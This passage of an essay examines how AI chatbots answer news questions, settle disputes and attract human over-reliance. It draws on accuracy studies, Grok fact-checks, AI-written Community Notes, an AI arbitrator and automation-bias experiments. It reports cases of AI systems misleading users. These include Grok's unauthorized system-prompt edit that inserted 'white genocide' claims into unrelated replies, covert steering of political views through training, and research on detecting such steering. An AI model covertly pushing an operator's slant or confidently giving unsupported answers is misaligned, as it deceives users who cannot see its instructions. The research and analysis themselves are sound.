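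Not counting sourcing problems, the journalists found significant issues in 9 per cent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, but in 40 per cent of answers to "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" This is some evidence that assistants do worse on contested questions. But the journalists also found significant issues in 47 per cent of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, a factual question, so assistants have trouble with fast-changing news as well.

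The raters worked for the organisations whose reporting the assistants used, and those organisations have a commercial interest in the result. The questions also asked assistants to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which may have made sourcing harder than it is in ordinary use. The systems tested are now well over a year old, and in the BBC's own evaluations the share of answers with a significant issue had already fallen from 51 to 37 per cent in about six months.

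A Polish research organisation presented a replication in January 2026, and Markowska's *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (2026) describes the results as similar. *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (Advanced Television, 2026) reports that in July the EBU was still using its 2025 figures to call for accountability from AI companies.

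Newer tests of other kinds have given better results. Over 14 days in February 2026, Suzgun and colleagues tested AI systems on 2,100 multiple-choice questions drawn from six regional BBC services. Each question had five options and one correct answer, which came from a BBC article. Gemini 3 Flash scored 95.6 per cent, Grok 4 95.0, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4, GPT-5 85.0 and the older GPT-4o mini 69.0. In a smaller comparison without the answer options, scores were on average 16 to 17 per cent lower. Over 70 per cent of the errors came from retrieving the wrong source or failing to retrieve the relevant content.

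*AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) tested three AI browsers on a simpler task, summarising one news article. A language model, which the researchers checked against human judgements, labelled each summary sentence as supported by the article, contradicted by it or unverifiable from it. On average, 82.8 per cent of the sentences were fully supported. The summaries also contained less political bias and negative emotion than the articles. Many readers would welcome this, but it means the browsers changed the tone of the reporting as well as its length.

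The gap between "broadly accurate" and "45 per cent with a significant issue" comes partly from whether sentences or whole answers are scored. If each sentence independently had an 82.8 per cent chance of being supported, a ten-sentence summary would have about a 15 per cent chance of being fully supported. Errors probably cluster, so the true figure may well be higher, and an unverifiable sentence can be true or harmless. But a system can produce mostly supported sentences and still include an unsupported one in most of its answers.

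AI systems have often cited sources incorrectly in tests. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) describes a test by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism in which ChatGPT Search tried to identify the sources of 200 quotations and was confidently wrong about 146. In a 2025 follow-up, AI search engines cited incorrect news sources 60 per cent of the time. Suzgun and colleagues cite earlier work in medicine suggesting that 30 to 50 per cent of individual statements in AI answers may lack adequate support from the sources given. These tests involved older systems, so current error rates may differ, but the results are still a reason to open the links.

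### Ambiguity collapse

An AI system can get every number right and still settle a question of meaning without telling the user. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) calls it "ambiguity collapse" when a language model meets a term with several legitimate interpretations and returns just one, bypassing the ways people normally argue about meaning. The definition covers vague terms, whose boundaries are unclear, but excludes words that plainly have one correct sense in context.

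One of the paper's cases is a school district in Iowa that had ChatGPT screen its library catalogue in 2023, instead of having staff review each book, to comply with a law against library books depicting "sex acts". The Bible contains passages that allude to sex acts, so whether the law covers it is debatable. If a model returns only "yes" or "no", nobody reading the resulting list can tell that the book was a borderline case. The paper suggests that users may need a short explanation of the arguments on each side.

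The paper's taxonomy contains nine risks, all of which could arise over the word "worked".

| Level | Risk | How it could arise in the town |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Deliberative closure | The resident never asks herself what she wants the limit to achieve. |
| Process | Pedagogical erosion | She gets less practice at reasoning through unclear questions. |
| Process | Displacement of interpretive authority | A company's model, and not the council, fixes what counts as success. |
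| Output | Epistemic narrowing | Noise and journey times drop out, and doubtful cases get a firm label. |
| Output | Normative smuggling | The decision to count only injuries looks like a neutral fact. |
| Ecosystem | Interpretive lock-in | The minutes adopt this meaning, and later reports copy it. |
| Ecosystem | Monoculture | Chatbots in every town use the same meaning. |
| Ecosystem | Breakdown of shared meaning | Neighbours get different meanings and talk past each other, or a vague goal that united them becomes too specific. |
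| Ecosystem | Diminished tolerance for ambiguity | People become less willing to leave a question open. |

People and institutions also settle what ambiguous terms mean. Gur-Arieh and colleagues think models are different because so many people put their questions to the same systems and often treat a polished output as the final answer. A court that fixes the meaning of a word also gives reasons that someone can challenge on appeal. The paper cites an experiment in which several models applied principles that Anthropic had written to guide its own AI, and disagreed about what counted as humanity's benefit in 85 per cent of scenarios. A user's choice of product can therefore determine which meaning she gets, but the paper argues that agreement between the models might be worse, because it would make one reading look like the only one.

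This conceptual paper does not measure how often ambiguity collapse happens or how much harm it does. It also acknowledges that models must often choose one meaning to be useful. The resident wanted an answer and might have found a list of definitions tiresome. Still, the chatbot could have begun with a short qualifier, such as "If by 'worked' you mean fewer injuries". The paper also describes a content-moderation system that checks each case against several paraphrases of the same rule. If the verdicts differ, the system sends the case to people as borderline.

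### Epistemia, and whether these systems can check anything

*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) defines "Epistemia" as a condition in which plausible wording replaces the evaluation of evidence, so people feel they know something without having done the work of judging it.

A language model generates text by assigning a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) based on the text so far, selecting one, and repeating the process. Training makes the output resemble human writing, but the paper argues that nothing in the process separates true continuations from false ones. It lists seven differences between this process and human judgement, concerning perception, the parsing of situations, experience, motivation, causal reasoning, awareness of one's own uncertainty, and values. It concludes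 that language models have no internal way to test or withdraw a claim, that larger models do not change this, and that adding search and other tools makes a system "more convincing rather than more knowing".

Evidence from search-connected systems does not fit this last claim well. When Suzgun and colleagues turned web search off, accuracy on the news questions fell from 89 to 97 per cent to between 51 and 61 per cent. When the chatbots retrieved a correct source, they almost always extracted the correct answer. Their answers therefore depended on documents outside the model as well as on what sounded plausible. The best system at spotting false premises caught 80 per cent of them, so at least some systems can reject a question instead of completing its pattern. Liu and colleagues also found that feeding information about conflicts back to a model made its answers more truthful on TruthfulQA,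 a standard benchmark.

A system can also check its draft by running code. If it writes a short program to combine the twelve studies, the computer calculates a fall of 6.5 per cent whether or not that number sounds plausible. The system can then correct its draft against this result.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues could reply that these checks are external to the model, and they accept that external mechanisms can constrain what a model produces. But people rely on external checks too. The resident can't know how many collisions the police recorded without looking at the log. In deciding how far to trust the whole system, including its search engine and its code, it matters less that the language model could not do the checking alone.

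The argument is more persuasive for steps that have no such check. A program will run without errors whether it includes all twelve studies or only the seven with comparison streets, and a search cannot establish that "worked" should mean fewer injuries. A system can write an equally fluent justification whichever choice it makes.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also claim that Epistemia persists when answers are accurate, because the harm is in skipping the evaluation. But someone who accepts a good doctor's diagnosis skips it too, and Hardwig thought that could be rational. They would reply that the doctor has formed and tested a belief, whereas the model has not. This difference matters less when a chatbot's answer links to the work of people who did test the claim, such as the researchers who ran the twelve studies. Readers may still stop at a confident paragraph instead of following the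 links. The paper infers that this is likely from older research on how fluent and confident speakers gain credibility, but does not test it on people using chatbots.

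## How AI answers come to settle disputes

When the resident read out the chatbot's figure at the meeting, the councillors were free to ignore it. The chatbot had no official role, and its answer carried weight only because nobody had a better one. But a council could come to rely on a chatbot much more formally. One way to follow that change is to ask who bears the burden of proof, meaning who loses if nobody produces more evidence.

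At first the chatbot is an optional aid. A resident can quote a figure from it, but if someone objects, she has to support the figure or the council has no reason to accept it.

A chatbot becomes a default first opinion when a council clerk has it summarise every report and puts the summary at the top of the council's papers. Formally, any councillor may still reject the summary. But most of the work falls on those who disagree, because they have to read the report and explain what is wrong, while those who agree can simply vote.

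Suppose the council then decides that the chatbot's figures will stand unless someone shows they are wrong. The shopkeeper who doubts a figure will now lose if she brings no evidence, even though nobody has shown that the figure is right.

Finally, the answer may become a binding decision. Each street's speed limit changes automatically based on the chatbot's answer about whether the limit has worked. Even proof of a mistake won't help the shopkeeper unless there is a procedure for reopening the decision and she can get a hearing.

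Institutions can stop at any of these steps, skip one or go back. The step to treating an answer as correct unless someone rebuts it can look like a technicality. English criminal courts took that step for computer evidence long before chatbots were widely used.

### The Post Office Horizon case

Sub-postmasters run local Post Office branches in the UK and must account for the money that passes through them. From the late 1990s, they did this with accounting software called Horizon. If Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office might prosecute the sub-postmaster. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) gives a reported total of more than 900 convictions for theft, fraud and false accounting based on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 in the 11 years before. Horizon was faulty, and many of the shortfalls did not exist.

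Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer-produced document in a criminal case to show two things. There had to be no reasonable grounds to think misuse had made the document inaccurate, and the computer had to have been working properly, or any fault had to have left the document unaffected. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing this test in 1997. Since 2000, courts have presumed that the computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The foreword to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) describes the presumption in simple terms as "the computer is always right", unless someone can show it is not.

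As the Institute of Advanced Legal Studies notes in *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020), the Law Commission referred to "mechanical instruments" and took the term to include computers. The comparison fits complex software poorly. A broken thermometer tends to give obviously wrong readings, but a program can work for years and fail only when an unusual series of events occurs.

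The accused can rebut the presumption by showing that the software may not have been working correctly, and the prosecution must then prove that it was. But a sub-postmaster saw only the totals on her screen, while the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, held the records of known faults that she needed as evidence. The prosecution still had to prove her guilt, but unless she produced such evidence, it could take the accuracy of the accounts for granted. The Post Office's failure to disclose what it knew about Horizon's faults also contributed to the convictions.

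General reliability is a weak basis for such a presumption. Suppose 10,000 branches use a program that reports a false shortfall at 10 of them each year, so it is correct for 99.9 per cent of branches. If 20 sub-postmasters steal money in the same year, the program will report 30 shortfalls, and a third of the people it implicates will be innocent. Prosecutors draw their cases from those 30 reports, so the program's accuracy across all 10,000 branches overstates how reliable its evidence is in court.

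An Act of Parliament quashed the convictions in May 2024 but left the presumption in place. The Ministry of Justice consulted on the presumption between January and April 2025. It proposed that any reform cover evidence generated by software, including AI, but not text messages, photographs or breathalyser readings. In a ministry press release, the minister Sarah Sackman criticised "no questions asked" acceptance of digital evidence. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* called for urgent reform and pointed to a bug in the court service's own software that had made evidence vanish or appear lost. The ministry promised to publish a summary of the responses, but the government that ran the consultation left office in 2026, and the presumption still appears to be in force.

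### Asking Grok who is right

Grok is a chatbot built into the social network X and developed by SpaceXAI, formerly called xAI. Anyone on X can tag Grok beneath a post, ask "is this true?" and get a public reply.

In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) studied 169,137 exchanges from March to May 2025. Users asked Grok to verify something in 17.8 per cent of them. The researchers classed another 12.5 per cent as "debate", which included questions such as "Who is right?" Most users in the sample had tagged Grok only once, and its replies usually reached small audiences.

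Grok's answer is an optional aid with no formal force. No person approves it before it appears. Someone who disagrees can't appeal, but can post a reply, ask again or try another chatbot. The fact-check button described in Somatirtha's *Elon Musk's Grok Adds Fact-Check Button to Fight Viral Misinformation* moves Grok closer to being a default first opinion, because users can get a verdict from an icon on the post without writing a question.

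For *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) collected 47,899 requests for verification from January and February 2026. Grok's median response time was 59 seconds. Of the posts it called true or false, it called 51.4 per cent true. Only 30.4 per cent of its answers named or linked to a source. Another 59.8 per cent referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest gave no support. A user who thinks an answer is wrong therefore often has no source to check, which makes the answer harder to rebut.

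The best available measure of Grok's reliability is how often it agrees with professional fact-checkers. Wack and Warren cite the latest version of a study by Renault and colleagues, who hired three fact-checkers to rate 188 posts. Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9 per cent of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3 per cent of the time. The abstract of an earlier version, *@Grok Is This True?*, reported a larger gap on 100 posts, with 54.5 per cent agreement for Grok and 64.0 per cent among the fact-checkers.

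Even a perfect system would score well below 100 per cent, because when two fact-checkers disagree, a third opinion can't match both of them. The result therefore doesn't show that Grok was wrong 42 per cent of the time. The newer figures suggest that Grok-3 agreed with the fact-checkers about as often as another fact-checker would have. They don't show that it made the same kinds of mistake, and they describe an older model.

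The answer also depends on which chatbot people ask. *@Grok Is This True?* reports that Grok and Perplexity, both of which people can tag on X, agreed on 52.6 per cent of the posts that both had rated. On 13.6 per cent, one rated the claim true and the other rated it false, so two people arguing about such a post could each cite a chatbot that supported them.

Fact-checkers have also found errors in AI answers about current news stories. From February 2026, the British charity Full Fact asked Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models about claims it was checking, shortly before publishing its own articles. One error was identifying a fake council poster as official.

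### AI-written Community Notes

X also has a slower system called Community Notes, which attaches short corrections to misleading posts. Volunteers propose and rate the notes, and X displays a note only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. Since September 2025, AI programs have been able to propose notes too. This follows the division of labour in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025), in which people and AI both write notes but only people rate them.

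The burden of proof is therefore the opposite of the one in the Horizon cases. If nobody rates an AI-written note, it stays hidden.

AI now writes much of X's Community Notes. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe the Community Writer, an AI program that their employer, SpaceXAI, built. In June 2026 it produced 41 per cent of all proposed notes and 52 per cent of those that X displayed, while using 22 per cent of volunteers' ratings. In *Grok, is this true?*, the publication Indicator had put the share for all AI writers at about 18 per cent in early January.

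Raters can reject any of these notes, but the program makes several choices first. It predicts which posts are worth a note, drafts several versions and discards the ones that seem unlikely to succeed. It may also delete a published note after as few as three poor ratings. On posts where both the program and someone else proposed a note, the program's came first 60 per cent of the time. Of the posts with a displayed note, 42 per cent had no human-written proposal. Miller and colleagues take this to mean that people saw the AI note, found it helpful and didn't feel the need to write another. It may also be that nobody looked for a better note once there was an adequate one to approve. In that case, the AI note was the default first opinion, even though people had the final say.

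For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) built an AI note writer and ran it on X for three months. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human-written notes on the same posts. Raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all rated the AI notes more highly on average, and the advantage was about 10 percentage points near the political centre. Li and Bakker had earlier worked with X staff on the proposal for AI-written notes.

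X nevertheless displayed only 13.07 per cent of the AI notes, compared with 18.02 per cent of the human ones. Timing may explain the gap. X gave AI writers access to a post only after enough users had flagged it, so human notes usually appeared first and collected more ratings, which the scoring system rewards. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher.

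These results all measure what raters found helpful, which may differ from what is true. Allen and colleagues, cited by Miller and colleagues, found that 97 per cent of the notes they examined on COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate, but those notes predate the AI writers.

### The AI arbitrator

In arbitration, the parties to a dispute agree to let a private arbitrator decide it instead of a court. The arbitrator's decision, called an award, is binding, and courts reopen awards only on narrow grounds.

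The American Arbitration Association launched an "AI arbitrator" in November 2025. Its announcement, *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), limits the service to construction disputes with two parties and no oral hearing. Both parties must opt in. According to the association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, the parties submit their claims and evidence, then confirm that the system has summarised them accurately. The system analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award with citations to the record. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, makes any changes and issues the award.

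The parties check the summary, so they can correct a misunderstanding before it affects the result. The human arbitrator can overrule the draft entirely, and McCormack, the association's president, stresses that the award remains the arbitrator's, as does the responsibility for catching errors. Still, the draft gives the arbitrator a default first opinion. The arbitrator can accept it with a signature, which makes it binding on the parties, but rejecting it may mean working through the documents again and writing new reasons.

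The American Arbitration Association (2025) claims that its AI arbitrator reduces costs by at least 35 per cent and time by 20 to 25 per cent, figures that McCormack attributes to early testing. These figures do not measure the quality of the awards. Troutman Pepper Locke's *The AI Arbitrator* explains that developers trained the system on the association's past awards and refined it with expert-labelled examples, so its drafts should resemble earlier decisions in similar cases. One could measure the drafts' influence by giving two groups of arbitrators the same file, showing the draft to only one group, and comparing their awards.

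### Judges, police and evidence

Some judges have consulted chatbots. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024), an American case, the parties disputed whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping". Kevin Newsom, one of the appeal judges, said in a separate opinion that he had put the question to chatbots, and suggested that such tools could help judges find the ordinary meaning of legal texts. The court decided the case on other grounds, so the chatbots' answers did not determine the outcome.

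The judiciary of England and Wales issued guidance on AI for its judges in December 2023 and revised it in 2025. The guidance describes AI as something that can be useful for tasks such as summarising text but recommends against using it for legal research or analysis. Judges remain personally responsible for whatever they issue in their name. Formally, AI remains an optional aid, and a higher court can still overrule the judge. However, the guidance does not generally oblige judges to describe their preparatory work. If an AI-written summary leaves out a party's best point, that party may never learn that the judge used AI, and researchers would struggle to measure how often this happens.

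AI may also affect a case before it reaches a judge. The Home Office's *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms* sets out plans for police in England and Wales to use AI to review and summarise evidence. The government aims to extend pilots of the summarising tools to all forces in 2027. Police and prosecutors must identify material that could help the defence, which is difficult when an average fraud case contains more than four million documents.

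Mondaq's *Disclosure's Black Box* argues that some decisions about relevance will move into the software's design, where the defence may find them hard to examine. In its example, a system searching for evidence about knowledge of a fraud may find every document containing the word "scheme" but miss an innocuous-looking email that would help the accused. To challenge the omission, the defence would have to show that a document it had never seen might have mattered. The sub-postmasters faced a similar problem, although officers searching by hand also miss documents.

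### The case for speed and low cost

A fair assessment compares these systems with the help people would otherwise have, as well as with a careful person who has unlimited time. For most people who doubted a post on X, the realistic alternative to Grok was no answer. Of the 29,294 posts that Wack and Warren compared with Community Notes data, 84.4 per cent had received no note of any kind, and only 3.3 per cent had a displayed one. When X displayed a note, it typically appeared 7.3 hours after the first request to Grok.

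Grok can also confirm that something is true. X does not display notes confirming that a post is accurate, although volunteers wrote 2,981 of them on the posts in the study. Professional fact-checkers seldom publish confirmations either. Wack and Warren found that only 8 per cent of verdicts from 39 fact-checking organisations were "true". Someone who doubts an accurate flood warning may find a quick confirmation more useful than another correction of a false story.

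The case for cheaper arbitration is similar. A builder owed a small sum may give up if pursuing it would cost more than the debt. Gorer (2026), in *AI Arbitration*, lists wider access to dispute resolution, lower costs and faster decisions among the aims of AI-assisted arbitration. Cutting costs by a third could make some of these claims worth bringing, but proving this would require counting new claims as well as measuring savings on existing ones.

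Some binding legal decisions are already made without a human judge weighing the evidence. Mondaq's *Change Is Coming To An (Online) County Court (Probably Not) Near You* points out that English courts can enter a default judgment against a defendant who does not respond to a money claim, without involving a judge. An automated system that at least read the claim and flagged obvious errors might be an improvement.

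Consistency is another possible benefit. If professional fact-checkers agree with one another only about 59 per cent of the time, a verdict depends partly on who checks the claim. A single system could apply the same method to every claim, but in practice a chatbot's answer can change with the wording of the question or the version of the model. A consistent system also repeats its mistakes. Faults in the Post Office's Horizon software affected branches across the country, while a careless bookkeeper might have made false accusations at only one.

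### Who controls the instructions

A company can change a chatbot's answers for every user by editing its system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each user's question. Users normally don't see these instructions.

On 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt for Grok's replies on X, and Grok began posting about "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes one case in which a user asked about a baseball player's salary and Grok responded by discussing the murder of white farmers and an anti-apartheid song. The replies stopped within a few hours, and many were deleted.

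xAI explained that an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, in violation of the company's policies. As Cheddar reported in *Grok chatbot focus on South African politics was unauthorized*, the company did not name the person responsible. IT-Online reported that xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts so that the public could review every change.

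People noticed this change because it was clumsy. If the new instruction had affected only answers to questions about South Africa, a user would have seen a fluent answer and had no reason to suspect that it would have been different the day before. A newspaper owner can also order a change in coverage, but the journalists would know and readers could compare editions. Chatbot users mostly see only their own conversations. Wihbey (2024), in *AI and Epistemic Risk for Democracy*, worries more generally that AI systems' judgements will increasingly influence what becomes public knowledge.

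Community Notes has some protection against this kind of control. X displays a note only after people who usually disagree with each other approve it, whereas Grok's replies don't need anyone's approval. If someone instructed the Community Writer to favour one political party, its notes would still need that approval, but the instruction could affect which posts received notes, because raters can't approve a note that nobody has proposed.

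Publishing the system prompt reveals only changes to the prompt, but a company can also change a model's answers through training. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compared Grok 3's answers about abortion in February 2026 with Grok 4.3's in July. The two versions differed significantly in what they said and in which users they answered. Grok 4.3 was more likely than Grok 3 to answer users who had presented themselves as conservative. Outsiders can't tell whether xAI intended this or it was a side effect of other training decisions.

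The audit also found that the change disappeared from the average if refusals counted as neutral. To see why, suppose that 5 is neutral on a scale of political positions, and a chatbot refuses to answer 95 out of 100 users. If the other five all get answers at 1, the average is 4.8. If a new version gives those five answers at 9, the average is 5.2. The average would barely move even though every answer had reversed.

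*Don't Change My View* (2025) presents a method for detecting from outside whether a provider has steered a model's views. One test used Grok 4's published system prompt and a version altered to favour a conservative Christian worldview, and the results suggested that the method can work on a long, realistic prompt. The researchers wrote this single altered prompt themselves, so a more careful attempt at steering might be harder to detect. A council that relied on a chatbot could take a simpler precaution by asking it the same questions every month and keeping the answers. If an answer changed, the council might not learn why, but it would know to check before the next vote.

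## Why people accept machine answers that are wrong

The more reliable a system is, the more often a check finds nothing wrong, so people check less and miss the rare errors. For example, a council that tests its chatbot with the same questions every month will find no errors in most months. After a year or two, someone may reasonably ask why the clerk still spends an afternoon on the test.

### The value of a check

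Suppose an answer has a probability *p* of being wrong, a check has a probability *d* of revealing the error, the error would do harm *L*, and the check costs *c*. Checking is worthwhile when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose the resident needs ten minutes to follow the links in an answer, that doing so would always reveal an error, and that she would spend an hour on apologies and corrections if she repeated a false figure at a meeting. If the chatbot is wrong one time in five, a check saves her 12 minutes on average, slightly more than the ten it takes. If the chatbot is wrong one time in fifty, a check still takes ten minutes but saves her only about one. Her calculation leaves out the harm to the town if the council votes on a false figure, so the amount of checking that suits her may be too little for the town.

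People can accept more wrong answers from a more accurate system if they check it less. If a chatbot gets 10 answers in 100 wrong and a user checks 80 of the 100 at random, she will miss two errors on average. If a better version gets only 4 wrong but she checks just 10 answers, she will miss between three and four.

People rarely do this calculation. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey explain both complacency and bias mainly through attention. They find that complacency arises when people have several things to do at once and manual tasks compete for attention with the automated one. A councillor with forty items on the agenda can't check everything, and is likely to skip checking a summary that has always been fine before.

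People may follow a wrong recommendation because they never looked at the contrary evidence, because they looked at it but trusted the machine more, or because they looked at it without taking it in. A reminder to check helps only in the first case.

### Students in a flight simulator

Psychologists were studying this problem in aviation long before chatbots existed. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. According to *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, eighty students used a joystick to track a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The researchers told these students that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and the map were always right.

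Over 100 events, the aid failed to announce six that needed a response and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41 per cent), while students without it missed 0.18 of them (3 per cent). Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65 per cent), although the correct information was on the same screen. One student followed none of them, and 23 per cent followed all six.

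Over all 100 events, the students with the aid got 88.7 right and those without it got 83.7. The aided students got about eleven more right than the others on the 88 events where the aid worked, and about six fewer on the 12 where it failed. The result stressed in the abstract of the published article, that the unaided students did better, is true only of those 12 events.

On average, the participants guessed that the aid announced about 81 per cent of events, when it actually announced 94 per cent. So people can follow a machine too readily even when they underestimate how reliable it is.

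These were students earning course credit, with no risk of a real crash, but experience may not help much. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes trials in which professional pilots flew a simulated route from Los Angeles to San Francisco and received a false warning of an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded them beforehand of five other indicators of a fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine anyway, then wrote in a questionnaire that the warning alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire.

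Skitka gave Aviation Today several explanations. People choose whatever takes the least mental effort, they try less hard when they share a task (even with a computer), and they tend to obey authority. Many see the computer as an authority. The student experiment doesn't show which of these explanations mattered most.

### Shaw and Nave's experiments

A cockpit aid gives a short instruction, but a chatbot also gives reasons, which might help people catch its errors or might make the errors more convincing. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), a preprint, reports three experiments with a chatbot, covering 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials. Cognitive surrender, the paper's term for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny in place of one's own intuition and deliberation, is a kind of deference. The paper contrasts it with cognitive offloading, in which the person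 keeps reasoning and uses the AI to help.

Participants answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which uses problems with a tempting wrong answer. For example, if a coffee and a biscuit cost £2.20 together, and the coffee costs £2 more than the biscuit, how much is the biscuit? Many people say 20p, but the answer is 10p. Participants with AI access had a chatbot, GPT-4o, next to each question and could use it or ignore it. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, with a short explanation each time.

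In the first experiment, held in a laboratory, 121 people worked alone and 238 could use the chatbot. Those with access consulted it on a little over half of the questions. When they did, they followed its answer 92.7 per cent of the time if it was right and 79.8 per cent of the time if it was wrong. People working alone got 45.8 per cent of the questions right. Those with access got 71.0 per cent right when the chatbot's answer was correct and 31.5 per cent when it was wrong, including questions on which they ignored it.

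The 79.8 per cent figure makes the chatbot look more harmful than it was. People working alone got more than half of the questions wrong, and the chatbot's wrong answer was the one people tend to choose anyway, so many of those who followed it would have made a mistake without it. The fall in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent is a better measure of the harm. If the chatbot affected only people who consulted it, its wrong answers reduced the number of correct responses by about 27 per 100 consultations (14.3 points divided by 0.528, the share of these questions on which people consulted it). By the same reasoning, its right answers increased the number by about 46 per 100 consultations.

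Access to the chatbot also made people more confident, even though about half of its answers were wrong. People with access rated their confidence at 77.0 out of 100 on average, compared with 65.3 for people without it. People who received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident than people who received fewer.

In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per question. On a question without the chatbot, the time limit reduced accuracy from 46.9 to 32.6 per cent. Regular users of the chatbot still got 71.3 per cent right under time pressure when its answer was correct, but only 12.1 per cent when it was wrong. So the chatbot could make up for lack of time, if it happened to be right. (People chose for themselves how much to use it, so regular users may have differed from the others in other ways.)

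The third experiment tested whether people would check more if they had a reason to. Some of its 450 participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each question whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0 per cent in the control group. They also accepted slightly more of its correct answers (92.2 per cent, compared with 87.6 in the control group), so they had not simply become more suspicious of it.

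Even so, they followed most of its wrong answers. Everyone in this group got both the pay and the feedback, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Feedback would also be hard to provide on questions such as whether the speed limit reduced collisions.

In all three experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its advice. But participants rated their trust after the task, so the ratings may partly reflect how the task went.

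Shaw and Nave count it as surrender whenever a participant followed a wrong answer from the chatbot. That would include someone who read the chatbot's explanation carefully and found it convincing, or who had already settled on the same wrong answer. The experiments therefore show how often people end up with the machine's answer, but provide less evidence of how much they thought before doing so. Shaw and Nave also accept that surrender can be sensible if the system is better than the person.

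The theory behind the experiments, which treats AI as a third system of thought beside intuition and deliberation, is more speculative. In *Before You Think*, Bergamaschi Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues (2026) argue that the theory captures something important but faces significant challenges in its current form. They favour a rival account called System 0, which several of them helped propose in 2024. The experimental results do not depend on which account is better.

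### When reliance beats working alone

Let *r* be the share of questions on which the chatbot is right. If people use it as they did in the first experiment, their expected accuracy is

71.0*r* + 31.5(1 − *r*) per cent.

This is higher than the 45.8 per cent they manage alone when

*r* > (45.8 − 31.5) / (71.0 − 31.5) = 14.3 / 39.5 ≈ 36.2 per cent.

A chatbot could be wrong more often than right and still leave its users better off on average, because a correct answer helps them more than a wrong one hurts them. The chatbot in the experiment was right about half the time, and people with access to it did slightly better overall than people without it.

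That is a valid defence of relying on AI. If the chatbot were right 90 per cent of the time, the same pattern of use would give accuracy of about 67 per cent, 21 points more than working alone. Telling these people to stop using it would make them worse at the task.

The average doesn't make the errors any easier to catch, though. On the one question in ten that this chatbot got wrong, its users would still be right only 31.5 per cent of the time, less often than without it. They wouldn't know which question that was, and they would probably be more confident than if they had worked alone.

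The calculation also weights every question equally. Mistakes may matter more on the questions the chatbot gets wrong, for example if it fails mostly on unusual cases, where mistakes are harder to correct. If they matter ten times as much, the break-even point rises to 143 / (143 + 25.2), or about 85 per cent. A chatbot that was right 80 per cent of the time would then improve its users' score but do them more harm than good.

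The break-even point also depends on how accurate people are without the chatbot. In the third experiment's control group, accuracy was 68.5 per cent with correct advice, 30.7 per cent with wrong advice and 42.4 per cent without the chatbot, so the break-even point was 31 per cent. With pay and feedback, the figures were 81.0, 45.5 and 64.2 per cent, and the break-even point was 53 per cent. Pay and feedback raised accuracy with the chatbot, but raised unaided accuracy more, so the chatbot had to be right more often to help.

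The same calculation for the flight simulator gives about 80 per cent, because the students rarely missed an event when they watched the gauges themselves, and an aid has to be very good to help people who are already good at the task.

All these figures rest on the assumption that people would use a better or worse chatbot in the same way, but the attention account suggests that they wouldn't. If a chatbot were nearly always right, people would probably consult it more and check it less, so their average accuracy would rise but they would accept a larger share of its errors.

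### Measuring appropriate reliance

Overall accuracy can't show whether someone relies on a system appropriately. A person who accepts every answer from a chatbot that is right 90 per cent of the time will also be right 90 per cent of the time, without having judged any of them. Researchers therefore need to measure at least how often people accept correct advice and how often they accept wrong advice. The difference between these two rates shows how well people tell good advice from bad. It is zero for someone who accepts everything or rejects everything.

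The acceptance rates in Shaw and Nave give the following gaps, in percentage points.

| Experiment and condition | Followed correct advice | Followed wrong advice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, chatbot available | 92.7% | 79.8% | 12.9 |
| Second, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 5.7 |
| Second, 30 seconds per question | 67.4% | 72.3% | −4.9 |
| Third, no pay or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 7.6 |
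| Third, pay and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 34.5 |

Most of the gaps are small. People who consulted the chatbot mostly accepted whatever answer it gave, and only pay and feedback made them much more selective. The negative gap under time pressure is probably not meaningful, because the paper found no reliable evidence that the time limit changed how selective people were.

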